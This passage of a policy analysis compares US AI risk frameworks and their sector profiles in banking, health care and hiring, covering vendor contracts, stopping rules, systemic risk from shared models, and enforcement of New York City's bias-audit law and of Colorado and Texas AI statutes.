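| Handle incidents | Must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach | Must report serious computer incidents to their regulator within 36 hours |
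| Track consent | Need written permission for some uses, but not for treatment, payment or ordinary operations | Must let customers opt out of some sharing |
| Handle rights requests | Must provide a copy of a patient's records within 30 days, with one extension | Depends mostly on state and foreign law |

Measure 2.10.1 therefore adds little for a bank whose AI system uses customer data, beyond a reminder that existing duties also apply to AI. Measure 2.10.3 goes further and takes the term "data subject" (the person the data describe) from European privacy law, which generally gives an organisation a month to answer a data subject's request. A US bank with no customers abroad may have few such requests to track. Federal law usually doesn't require it to offer customers an opt-out before sending their data to an AI supplier that works on its behalf.

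HIPAA's deadlines are easy to audit. An inspector can take 50 requests for records, compare the dates, and count the late responses. The risk analysis that HIPAA requires is harder to judge because the law doesn't prescribe a method. HIPAA does offer a procedure with clear criteria for removing identities from patient data. Under this procedure, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and most dates, and must not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains.

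That procedure applies to stored records, so the borrowed part of the privacy commitment is concrete for those records but vague about what a model has learned from them. A language model may memorise a passage from a doctor's note and repeat it to a stranger. Correcting an error in a patient's record does not change a model already trained on the old version. A hospital could test for memorisation by giving the model the first half of some training notes and counting how often it completes them word for word, but HIPAA doesn't specify such a test.

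Job applicants have a different mix of protections. HIPAA generally does not cover an employer's personnel files, even when they contain medical details, but disability law requires employers to keep such details confidential and separate from other files. This matters to applicants who have to disclose a condition to get an accommodation. An auditor can check who has access to a file, but it is harder to tell whether a hiring tool inferred the same condition from a recorded interview.

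### What a buyer can demand

Most banks, hospitals and employers buy their AI, so their suppliers hold much of the evidence about it. Under GV-6.1.1 of the FS AI RMF, an organisation sets up a process for choosing AI suppliers, with criteria on security, privacy, due diligence and contracts. Under MG-3.1.5, it monitors the risks from suppliers, including whether they keep to their contracts. Banks already had similar duties for customer information. The regulators' guidelines call on them to choose service providers carefully, require those providers by contract to protect the data, and monitor them where the risk justifies it.

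Neither objective has a threshold for compliance in Illinois Lawyer Now's paraphrase, but a contract can set one. A bank could require its chatbot supplier to report a breach within 24 hours and to give 30 days' notice before changing the model. Compliance with MG-3.1.5 could then be checked by comparing dates. If the contract promises only "reasonable security", the bank will learn very little from monitoring it, however carefully it does so.

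Banks can use the Treasury's cybersecurity goals as a common list in these negotiations. The table shows the number of controls at each level, for two of the functions and in total.

| Organisation | Govern | Protect | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any critical infrastructure operator | 10 | 32 | 81 |
| Supplier with no sensitive data or critical work | 16 | 46 | 113 |
| Supplier with sensitive data or critical work | 27 | 59 | 167 |
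| Financial institution, baseline | 64 | 49 | 208 |

(The U.S. Treasury gives 208 as the total in the last row, but its figures for the individual functions add up to 198.) A supplier that handles sensitive data has more controls for protecting systems than the baseline for a bank, but far fewer for governance. This seems reasonable, because the bank remains responsible for the decision to use the supplier. A shared list should also help small banks, since a supplier will find it harder to refuse something all its customers expect than one credit union's unusual demand. But the goals are voluntary, and they cover the supplier's cybersecurity, not the quality of its model.

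The Cyber AI Profile draft is more ambitious, recommending that buyers make sure a supplier's training methods and input data are "accessible and transparent" and test how well its AI withstands attack before adopting it for defence. Large buyers may manage some of this, but many others will have to rely on the supplier's statements. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* accordingly covers checking whether providers' attestations meet the customer's own control objectives. An attestation can be good evidence that a supplier restricts access to its servers, but it does not establish that the model works for a particular bank's customers.

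PEAT's focus area on responsible vendors puts employers in a similar position. Before buying a video interview tool, an employer can ask people with disabilities to try it, and can check whether the captions work and an applicant can pause. It can also negotiate access to its own selection records, which it needs for New York City's bias audit. But it cannot see whose interviews the vendor used to train the scoring model, or whether any of those people had a speech impairment. A contract can require the vendor to disclose this, but the employer would usually have to take the answer on trust.

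### A hospital that uses a general-purpose model

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose language model to draft discharge summaries, the documents that tell patients and their family doctors what happened and which medicines to take. The model runs on the developer's servers, and a hospital doctor checks each draft. Because the developer handles patient data for the hospital, HIPAA requires a contract that limits how the developer may use the data. The developer must also report breaches and, where feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends.

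| Question | Evidence with the developer | Evidence with the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What is in use? | Model version, training sources, notices of changes | Inventory entry, settings, the records the model can reach |
| Does it work? | Results on general medical benchmarks | Errors in a sample of its own summaries |
| Are patient data safe? | Security audit, protection of the model's weights, deletion records | Risk analysis, staff access logs |
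| Can someone misdirect it? | Results of the developer's attack tests | Tests with instructions hidden in referral letters |
| What happens after a failure? | Server logs, cause of the fault, repairs | Corrected summaries, notices to patients and doctors |

The hospital can check everything in the right-hand column itself. In the middle column, it can repeat some of the attack tests and benchmarks, but it cannot confirm that the developer deleted every copy of a patient's notes. If the developer lied, the hospital can rely on the deletion certificate in court, but that would not undo any harm to the patient.

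Even the hospital's own tests depend on information from the developer. Suppose specialists review 300 summaries a month and find a wrong medicine or dose in six (2%). The developer then announces an update, and the next month they find such errors in 15 (5%). Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 20, so the hospital has good reason to suspect the update and return to the old version if it can.

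If the developer makes the same update halfway through the month without announcing it, the review will mix summaries from both versions and find perhaps ten or eleven errors. A difference that large from six would occur by chance about one time in four, so the hospital might well do nothing. Advance notice of changes is therefore one of the most valuable terms the hospital can put in the contract. If the developer refuses, the hospital can run the same 50 invented cases through the model every morning and look for a sudden change in the drafts. This check is crude, because the model's wording already varies from day to day, but it doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

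## Risk limits, stopping rules and harms to society

If the hospital's morning check shows a sudden change in the drafts, someone has to decide what to do. A stopping rule states in advance which results are bad enough to stop using the model, who can switch it off, and what has to happen before anyone switches it back on. Sector profiles tend to drop commitments of this kind, along with commitments about harm to people who never deal with the organisation.

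### When to stop, according to NIST

*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's AI RMF, states that if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage that risk. NIST's examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and a risk of catastrophe. UC Berkeley supported this wording in comments on a draft and pointed out that NIST's security guidance already had a scale for rating impacts that included "catastrophic adverse effect".

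But the organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so it also decides when a risk has become unacceptable. NIST accepts that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable.

The Playbook gives some help with setting a tolerance. Its *Govern* section, which covers policies and roles, describes a common method in which an organisation multiplies the impact of a harm by its likelihood and places the score on a scale, such as red, amber and green. Suppose a hospital rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. A fault that could kill a patient but almost never occurs scores 5 (5 × 1), the same as a spelling mistake in nearly every letter (1 × 5). If the hospital stops systems only at 15 or above, neither problem would stop a system. The method helps sort a long list of risks, but it needs a separate rule for rare disasters, and NIST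 does not say what score should stop a system.

The *Manage* part of NIST's Playbook also covers switching systems off (Manage 2.4). An organisation may need to do this when a risk exceeds its tolerance, when it lacks the capacity to fix the problem, or when the available fixes would not meet legal requirements. NIST suggests setting thresholds for deactivation, keeping records for any later investigation, finding the root cause, and setting criteria for redeploying the repaired parts. It also recommends backup systems. If a hospital turns off faulty sepsis alerts, for example, its nurses need to know how to screen patients without them, or turning the alerts off could do more harm than leaving them on.

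These are the right headings for a stopping rule, and an organisation could fill them in briefly. For example, the bank whose specialists check 400 chatbot answers a month could switch the chatbot off if 14 or more are wrong. The head of customer service or the manager on duty at night could do this without asking anyone. The bank would restart the chatbot only after it had found the cause and a new test of 400 questions had produced no more than eight wrong answers. A repaired chatbot that gets 1% of questions wrong would pass this test about 98% of the time, compared with about 2% for one that still gets 4% wrong.

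### Stopping rules in the profiles

None of the four documents on hiring, health care, finance and generative AI contains such a rule. The table lists the passages in each that come closest.

| Document | Closest passages | Numerical limit | Named person who can stop the system | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | Approval thresholds (GV-1.3-002), plan to halt (GV-1.3-007), deactivation (MG-2.4) | None; the organisation sets its own | None; staff escalate to a "risk management authority" | None |
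| FS AI RMF | Human supervision (GV-3.2.1), monitoring (MS-2.4.1), incident response (MG-4.1.6) | None in these objectives | None | None in these objectives |
| PEAT's hiring framework | Focus areas on oversight, incidents and monitoring | None | None | None |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Elements on governance, monitoring and safety reports | None | None | None |

The Generative AI Profile comes closest to setting risk limits and stopping rules. It repeats the AI RMF's examples of unacceptable risk and suggests having a plan to halt any system that presents one. Under GV-1.3-002, an organisation sets minimum performance thresholds as part of a "go/no-go" decision on deployment. A company could set its threshold at 60% correct answers and still follow this advice. It also could not easily find a better figure elsewhere. The Secure Controls Framework lists no applicable control for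 the neighbouring action on sorting systems into risk tiers.

In finance, the lack of a named person is deliberate. KPMG describes the FS AI RMF as "role-agnostic", with no instructions for particular roles, because a credit union with 30 staff and a multinational bank do not have the same job titles. That is a fair reason not to name a chief risk officer, but it does not explain why an objective couldn't require each bank to name someone. The OCC does not expect a bank to have a separate risk appetite for AI, so a bank can also include AI in its existing limits. However, a limit on total credit losses does not specify when the manager on duty should switch off a chatbot.

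Part of the loss comes from building profiles out of the Core's subcategories. NIST put its sentence about ceasing development in the framework's introduction, while the FS AI RMF expands the Core's 72 subcategories. These cover the decision to proceed (Manage 1.1) and the means of deactivation (Manage 2.4), but none states that an organisation should stop when the risk is unacceptable. A profile writer can therefore work carefully through all 72 and unintentionally omit the framework's strongest sentence.

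### What a refusal adds

By contrast, the developer of an AI system that counts as a medical device generally may not sell it until the FDA agrees, unless the FDA has exempted that type of device from review. For most AI devices, the developer has to show that the product is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. If the FDA is not persuaded, the developer can't sell the product but can submit more data or apply by another route.

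The evidence can include a limit that everyone knows in advance. IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Before the FDA authorised it in 2018, the developer tested it in a trial with 900 patients. The targets were to identify 85% of patients with the disease and to clear 82.5% of those without it, and the program achieved 87% and 91%. A result of 70% on either target would have been an obvious failure, whatever the developer's own risk tolerance.

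The FDA can also order a company to stop distributing a device already on the market if the device would probably cause serious injury or death. It seldom needs to, because companies usually recall faulty products themselves, knowing that the agency can issue an order.

This system has weaknesses. A device judged by comparison with an older one only has to match it, the FDA never reviews decision support software that meets the exemption, and reviews delay useful products. But under the FDA's procedure, a company cannot sell a device if the evidence for it is poor or missing, whereas the AI RMF and the four sector documents let an organisation with no evidence carry on until somebody inside it decides to stop.

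*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar burden of proof for the most capable AI systems. Regulators would set an acceptable probability for each kind of large-scale harm, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. Its illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. For now, frontier developers choose their own conditions for pausing.

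As written, these limits lack a period. If 1 in 1,000 applied to each developer each year, ten developers could run a combined risk over 20 years of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

which few people would call acceptable. Proof is the harder problem. Wasil and colleagues cite the rule that a US nuclear reactor design should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. To confirm that rate from experience alone with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. They instead calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they can test. No one has a comparable list of parts for a democracy that is losing its grip on what is true. The proposal is more convincing as an argument about who should set the limit than as a set of limits.

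### Harms outside the organisation

In the AI RMF, NIST defines harm very broadly, including harm to communities, society, the environment and the planet, and notes that the people harmed are not always users of the system. But an organisation's risk process mostly covers what the organisation can see and control, and the gap between that and NIST's definition differs for each harm.

Under Measure 2.12, an organisation assesses and documents the environmental impact of training and running its models. The Generative AI Profile adds a suggestion to measure or estimate energy and water use, but NIST acknowledges there that no agreed method exists. The quantities are also tiny for most deployers. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a bank whose chatbot answers a million questions a month uses 240 kilowatt-hours, roughly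 a quarter of an average US home's monthly use, so its risk committee can reasonably spend its time on other risks. The impact becomes large only when added up across all of a data centre's customers, and the data centre's operator is much better placed to do that.

False information creates two problems. The first is individual errors. If a bank's chatbot misstates a fee, the bank can count the error and correct it. The second is the effect on the public when many people use AI to produce convincing false articles or images. A developer could test how often its model agrees to write a fake news report, say in 500 attempts, but the result would not show how many people read such reports, believed them, or would have believed a human forgery just as readily. The Generative AI Profile lists information integrity among its twelve risks, but neither PEAT's focus areas nor the elements of the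 health guidance include an equivalent.

Effects on jobs get the least attention. The Generative AI Profile mentions labour markets once, as an example of a risk beyond any single organisation, but employment is not among its twelve risks. PEAT's framework is about who gets a job, so an employer could follow all of it and still replace half its staff with software. A firm can count the positions it cuts, but it cannot tell whether the people who held them found other work or whether lower prices created jobs elsewhere. New York State took a small step in 2025 by adding a question about automation to the form employers use to give notice of mass layoffs.

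The last of these harms arises when many firms rely on one model. Suppose ten banks each use a fraud-detection model with a 2% chance of failing badly in any year. The chance that all ten banks are affected in the same year is 2% if they share one model, but practically zero if they use ten different models that fail independently.

| | Each bank's risk in a year | Chance that all ten fail together |
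|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 2% | 0.02¹⁰, practically zero |
| One shared model | 2% | 2% |

Every bank would meet a 3% limit in both cases. Checking each firm separately against a limit therefore cannot reveal the difference, however strict the limit is.

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation report lists dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets among the main ways AI could make the financial system less stable. One of its twelve sound practices deals with suppliers, including concentration, but the practices are a voluntary "menu" for individual institutions. A bank that lines up a second supplier has no way to find out whether its competitors' second supplier is the same company, or whether both suppliers have built their products on the same underlying model.

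The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts and submit them to regulators. Regulators can use these registers to add up exposures across firms and identify the suppliers on which too many firms depend. They can then oversee those suppliers directly.

### Consulting the people affected

People outside an organisation may notice harms that its own staff miss, so the AI RMF includes several commitments to consult them. Under Measure 1.3, an organisation consults affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". NIST suggests in the Playbook that organisations let those communities report negative impacts, contest results and opt out. Elsewhere, NIST recommends a wider range of input from interested parties "when properly resourced". An organisation that is short of money or has a high risk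 tolerance can easily skip all these steps.

The financial version is broader and weaker. Map 5.2.2 calls for engagement with stakeholders and for action plans. The action plans are an improvement because an auditor can ask to see them. But "stakeholders" can mean shareholders, department heads or the chatbot's supplier, so a bank could satisfy the objective without talking to any borrowers. Under Map 4.1.3, another objective in Illinois Lawyer Now's summary, the organisation tells relevant stakeholders about legal risks but doesn't have to consult them.

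A minimum number of people consulted would be a poor pass mark. If a problem affects 5% of a bank's customers and the bank interviews 12 customers at random, there is a 54% chance that none of them has experienced it. Interviewing 12 customers who have recently missed a payment would tell the bank much more about how its chatbot treats people in financial difficulty.

US government agencies follow a firmer procedure when they write regulations. They generally publish a proposal, accept comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. A profile could include a small version of this procedure, in which the bank records who took part, what they objected to, and what it changed or why it changed nothing. The record would not prove that the bank had listened, but a vague meeting with "stakeholders" would no longer be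 enough. Map 5.2.2 currently has no defined method, so the commitment to consult affected people has dropped out of the financial framework.

### The instruction to revise the AI RMF

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. This instruction is in the plan's section on free speech, which argues that AI systems should pursue objective truth and that government policy should not interfere with free expression. The concern about speech has some basis, because US law protects most false statements from government punishment, and a company might treat even a voluntary federal standard on misinformation as pressure to suppress lawful opinions. The same reasoning is harder to apply to climate change, where the information at issue could be an estimate of a data centre's emissions.

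How much the revision removes will depend on how literally NIST reads the instruction. NIST's chapter on framing risk does not name any of the listed subjects, though it refers to "energy and environmental implications". Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact but does not mention climate change, so NIST could leave it alone under a literal reading or might delete it under a broader one.

The language on diversity is easier to find. The third category under Govern gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in an organisation's workforce, and NIST suggests in the Playbook that organisations bring in outside expertise where they lack these. The White House's instruction does not mention accessibility, but the word appears in the same sentence as terms the instruction does mention, and accessibility is the main subject of PEAT's hiring framework. NIST also uses "diversity"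 to mean a range of views, as in its advice on input from interested parties, so deleting every use of the word would remove more than the White House asked for.

The revision is still unfinished more than sixteen months after the instruction. NIST's website gives no date for it, and the Playbook is due to change only after the framework does. Version 1.0 remains available. A deletion by NIST would not alter the FS AI RMF, because the Cyber Risk Institute publishes that text and would decide whether to make the same change in a later edition.

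### Why these commitments drop out

A commitment can drop out because nobody knows how to measure the harm, because nobody in particular is responsible for it, or because a government has ordered the commitment removed.

| Commitment | Can anyone measure it? | Who could be responsible? | Does the Action Plan's instruction affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when risk is unacceptable | Yes, for errors that people can count | The deployer, if it names someone | No |
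| Limit environmental cost | Partly; there is no agreed method | Data centre operators and developers | Perhaps |
| Limit false information | Outputs yes, effects on the public hardly | Developers, for outputs | Yes |
| Limit harm to employment | Job cuts yes, wider effects only roughly | No single firm | No |
| Avoid reliance on one model | Yes, with data from every firm | A regulator | No |
| Consult affected people | Yes, through records | The deployer | Perhaps |

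NIST declined to set a tolerance in 2023, and both PEAT's framework and the Generative AI Profile came out in 2024. The Action Plan came later, so it cannot explain that decision or anything missing from the two documents. Most of the losses so far have more ordinary causes. The plan may well cause others later, particularly if the writers of future profiles start from a revised AI RMF and never see what NIST removed.

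Each cause also needs a different remedy. Better measurement methods would help with environmental impact but not with stopping rules, since a bank can already count its chatbot's mistakes and only has to name someone who can act on them. Harms dropped from a framework for political reasons are no harder to measure than before. A company that wants to keep assessing its effects on society can use ISO/IEC 42001, which has a control for that purpose and is not a NIST document.

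There is a good argument that profiles should leave out society-wide harms. Deciding whether cheaper banking is worth the loss of 5,000 call centre jobs means deciding who should gain and who should lose, and a bank's risk committee was not elected to do that. A single firm also achieves little by acting alone. If one of ten banks gives up the most popular model to reduce the sector's reliance on it, that bank ends up with a worse product and the other nine carry on as before, whereas a legislature can bind all ten. Finally, requiring a credit union to write a page about harm to the planet may only convince its staff that the whole profile is paperwork.

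This argument is largely right about limits. A hiring or finance profile would have no authority to set an acceptable level of unemployment and no sensible basis for choosing one. The argument is a much weaker reason for leaving out evidence, because legislatures and regulators need facts that only firms hold. They cannot judge whether too many banks depend on the same model if no bank records which underlying model its fraud detection uses. The argument also doesn't cover stopping rules, because a chatbot that misleads a bank's customers is clearly the bank's responsibility.

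A finance profile could therefore leave the limit to regulators and still require each bank to list, in a standard format, the model and supplier behind every critical function. This would add only a few columns to the AI inventory that banks are already supposed to keep under GV-1.6 of the FS AI RMF. A regulator could then compare the inventories and quickly see whether the banks all depend on the same model.

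## Audits, inspections and penalties

A bank could leave half its AI systems out of its inventory, and nobody would know unless an outsider checked. Failures to follow most practices in the sector profiles would also go unnoticed without an outside check. A written rule is more likely to change what people do if an outsider checks whether they follow it and can penalize them if they don't.

### Five outside checks

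Organisations that build or use AI in the United States may face several kinds of outside check. The table compares five of them.

| Check | Who pays | Who picks the checker | What the checker inspects | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examination | Banks, mostly through fees to their supervisors | The bank's type of charter largely decides | Records, staff and controls across the bank | Orders, fines, limits on business, at worst closure |
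| Hospital accreditation | The hospital | The hospital, from a few approved bodies | Care and records, in a visit at least every three years | Accreditation, and with it one route to Medicare payments |
| FDA clearance | The developer | Nobody; there is one FDA | Evidence about one product | The right to sell it |
| New York City bias audit | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor | Selection rates for one tool | Nothing for a bad ratio; a daily fine for having no audit |
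| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation | The organisation | Its policies and processes for AI | The certificate, and perhaps some customers |

In every row, the organisation under inspection pays for the inspection. This apparent conflict of interest matters much less where the organisation cannot choose its inspector. An employer in New York can get quotes from several auditors and hire the one that seems least likely to cause trouble. Even an auditor who meets the city's independence rules may want to be hired again the next year.

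An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors at random to about half of the factories they studied, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories polluted less. Employers in New York have less reason to want a false result, because no ratio breaks the city's law, but most would still not want to publish a ratio as low as 0.50.

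Examiners and auditors also differ in how much they can see. Bank examiners can demand internal records and question staff, and some work on site all year at the largest banks. An auditor in New York City might see only a spreadsheet of selection rates. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

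A certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 examines more of the organisation but does not judge any single product. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Dhiman. A supplier could keep the certificate while selling a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases, as long as it follows its own processes for testing the model and recording the results.

Some of the most powerful inspectors have the fewest AI standards they can enforce. Bank examiners can restrict a bank's business, but not merely because it departed from the April 2026 model guidance. The Joint Commission can withdraw accreditation, but its AI guidance was not a condition of accreditation when published. New York City has a precise rule on hiring tools and assigned enforcement to a consumer protection agency. Of the five, only FDA clearance combines real power with evidence about a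 particular product, and it applies only to software that counts as a medical device.

### The early record in New York City

Employers have to publish their bias audits, so outsiders can try to count them. About five months after enforcement of Local Law 144 began, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

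Wright and colleagues give several possible reasons for a missing audit, and not all of them involve a violation, so we can't conclude that 95% of the employers were breaking the law.

| Why an investigator finds no audit | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
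| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It posted the audit where hardly anyone would look | Probably |

From outside, these employers all look the same. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", meaning that investigators can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The calculation they would like to make is

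compliance rate = employers with a posted audit ÷ employers with a covered tool

and they have only the first number. If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 90% of those 20 complied. If 200 did, 9% complied. The students would have found the same 18 audits either way.

Employers decide how much weight a tool's output carries, so the law may cover the same software at one company but not at another. Applicants can't see how an employer weighs their scores, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

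This freedom may also make the published results look better than they should. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 has more reason than one with 0.95 to reduce the weight it officially gives the tool, or to keep the audit private. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that 96% of the ratios in the reports collected by Wright's team were above 0.8. The tools' ratios may really be that high, or lower ratios may be missing from the published reports.

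Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and, after hundreds of hours, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all such software, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law. The researchers knew of no public collection of audits kept by the city. Some employers or auditors had posted a new report over the previous year's at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had properly saved it.

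The reports that Gerchick and colleagues did find often lacked data on applicants' sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men, 104 of 400 women, and 20 of 200 people whose sex the employer did not record. The published ratio for women is 0.87. If all 200 people in the third group were women, the real ratio would be 0.69. That is the extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below four-fifths.

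### The State Comptroller's audit

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of the city's enforcer, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints.

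In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer in question, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

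DCWP received two complaints in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). Lost calls probably explain only part of this low number. If three-quarters of real complaints were also lost, people would have made only about eight, in a city with millions of workers. Most applicants probably don't know that software scored them, let alone that the score counted enough to bring the tool under the law.

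DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the posting of results. DCWP had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and did not ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have. Because all 32 companies had published something, even a perfect review of them would have provided no information about employers that had published nothing.

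DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that rarely looks for violations is unlikely to find many. DCWP fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate those the auditors had flagged.

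It is unclear how far DCWP could have gone on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not let it investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it gains if employers expect tougher enforcement.

On paper, the fines are large enough to matter. They range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. But an employer that thinks only about cost also considers its chance of being caught. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure), it saves money only if the chance of paying the maximum fine is above

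20,000 ÷ 547,500 ≈ 3.7%

Given DCWP's record up to 2025, an employer could reasonably have estimated that the chance was lower. Publishing an audit is also risky, because a low ratio may lead to a discrimination lawsuit that could cost far more than the city's fine.

### What has changed since the audit

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026. The mayor has since expanded the agency's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects algorithmic decision-making to be among the areas DCWP scrutinises most, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the commissioner emphasised enforcing existing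 laws in a speech shortly before a City Council hearing in October.

But the rules on hiring tools have not changed. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists planned rules on hidden fees, funeral prices and horse-drawn cabs, but none on automated hiring. The agenda is incomplete, since it also omits a proposed rule on AI chatbots that WilmerHale mentions. Still, employers will probably remain free for now to decide how much weight to give a tool.

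A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP. The office would receive complaints and recommend enforcement but, according to Hoodline, would not impose penalties itself. A better complaints portal would help applicants who already suspect something. DCWP would do more about employers that post nothing by picking 50 large ones and asking each which tools it uses and how much weight it gives the tools' scores.

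### Legal rewards for following a framework

A state can also offer legal protection against penalties to organisations that follow a voluntary general framework. Colorado's original AI Act, signed in May 2024, required organisations that used AI for consequential decisions to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. They could demonstrate this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Act also gave a defence to organisations that found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise followed a recognised framework, and it named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

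No company was able to test this defence under an enforced law. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, Colorado postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as imposing duties on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision.

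The replacement for Colorado's AI law drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Without the duty, companies have less need for a defence, but they also lose one of the few legal reasons to adopt the AI RMF.

Texas has a narrower provision, in force since January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant is not liable if it discovers its violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. An internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A company that follows the profile but never finds the problem gets no protection under this provision.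 Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes it as a rule about self-discovery.

The protection could be valuable, since the penalty for a violation that cannot be cured is between $80,000 and $200,000. For other violations, a company has 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can sue. But Texas prohibits AI discrimination only if it is intentional, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. A bias test is most likely to find an unintended gap between groups, and a company would seldom need the protection for that.

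The statute also doesn't define substantial compliance, which is hard to judge for a profile with just over 200 optional suggestions. A company could follow 150 of the easier ones and skip those that involve testing. The provision doesn't explicitly require the defendant to have fixed the violation, as Colorado's defence did, though a court might well expect it.

Such rewards can favour real controls or paperwork, depending on what a company has to do to earn them. If general compliance with the AI RMF is enough, the easiest way to earn the reward is to compile written policies. Rewarding companies for discovering violations is better, because they have to look for problems to find them.

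Without such a reward, a company that tests its system for violations can raise its own expected penalty. Suppose a company suspects a violation that carries a $200,000 penalty, and the attorney general has a 5% chance of finding it unaided. The expected penalty is $10,000. If the company tests its system and keeps the results, the chance might rise to 40% and the expected penalty to $80,000, so its lawyers may advise against testing. If the law protects companies that discover their own violations, testing becomes the safer choice. New York City's employers have no equivalent protection. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered it to employers whose published audits reveal a disparity.

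A state that wanted to reward testing rather than paperwork could require a company claiming a defence to show a test result dated before the first complaint and proof that it fixed the problems it found. Policies written after the attorney general's letter would then not count as a defence.

### Incident reports

Inspections are only occasional, so regulators also rely on organisations to report their own failures. The main US reporting duties were not written with AI in mind and miss many of the ways it can go wrong.

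| Setting | What an organisation must report | To whom and when | What may stay in an internal log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused; manufacturers also report some malfunctions | Manufacturers to the FDA, usually within 30 days; hospitals to the FDA or the manufacturer within ten working days | Failures of software that is exempt from device rules |
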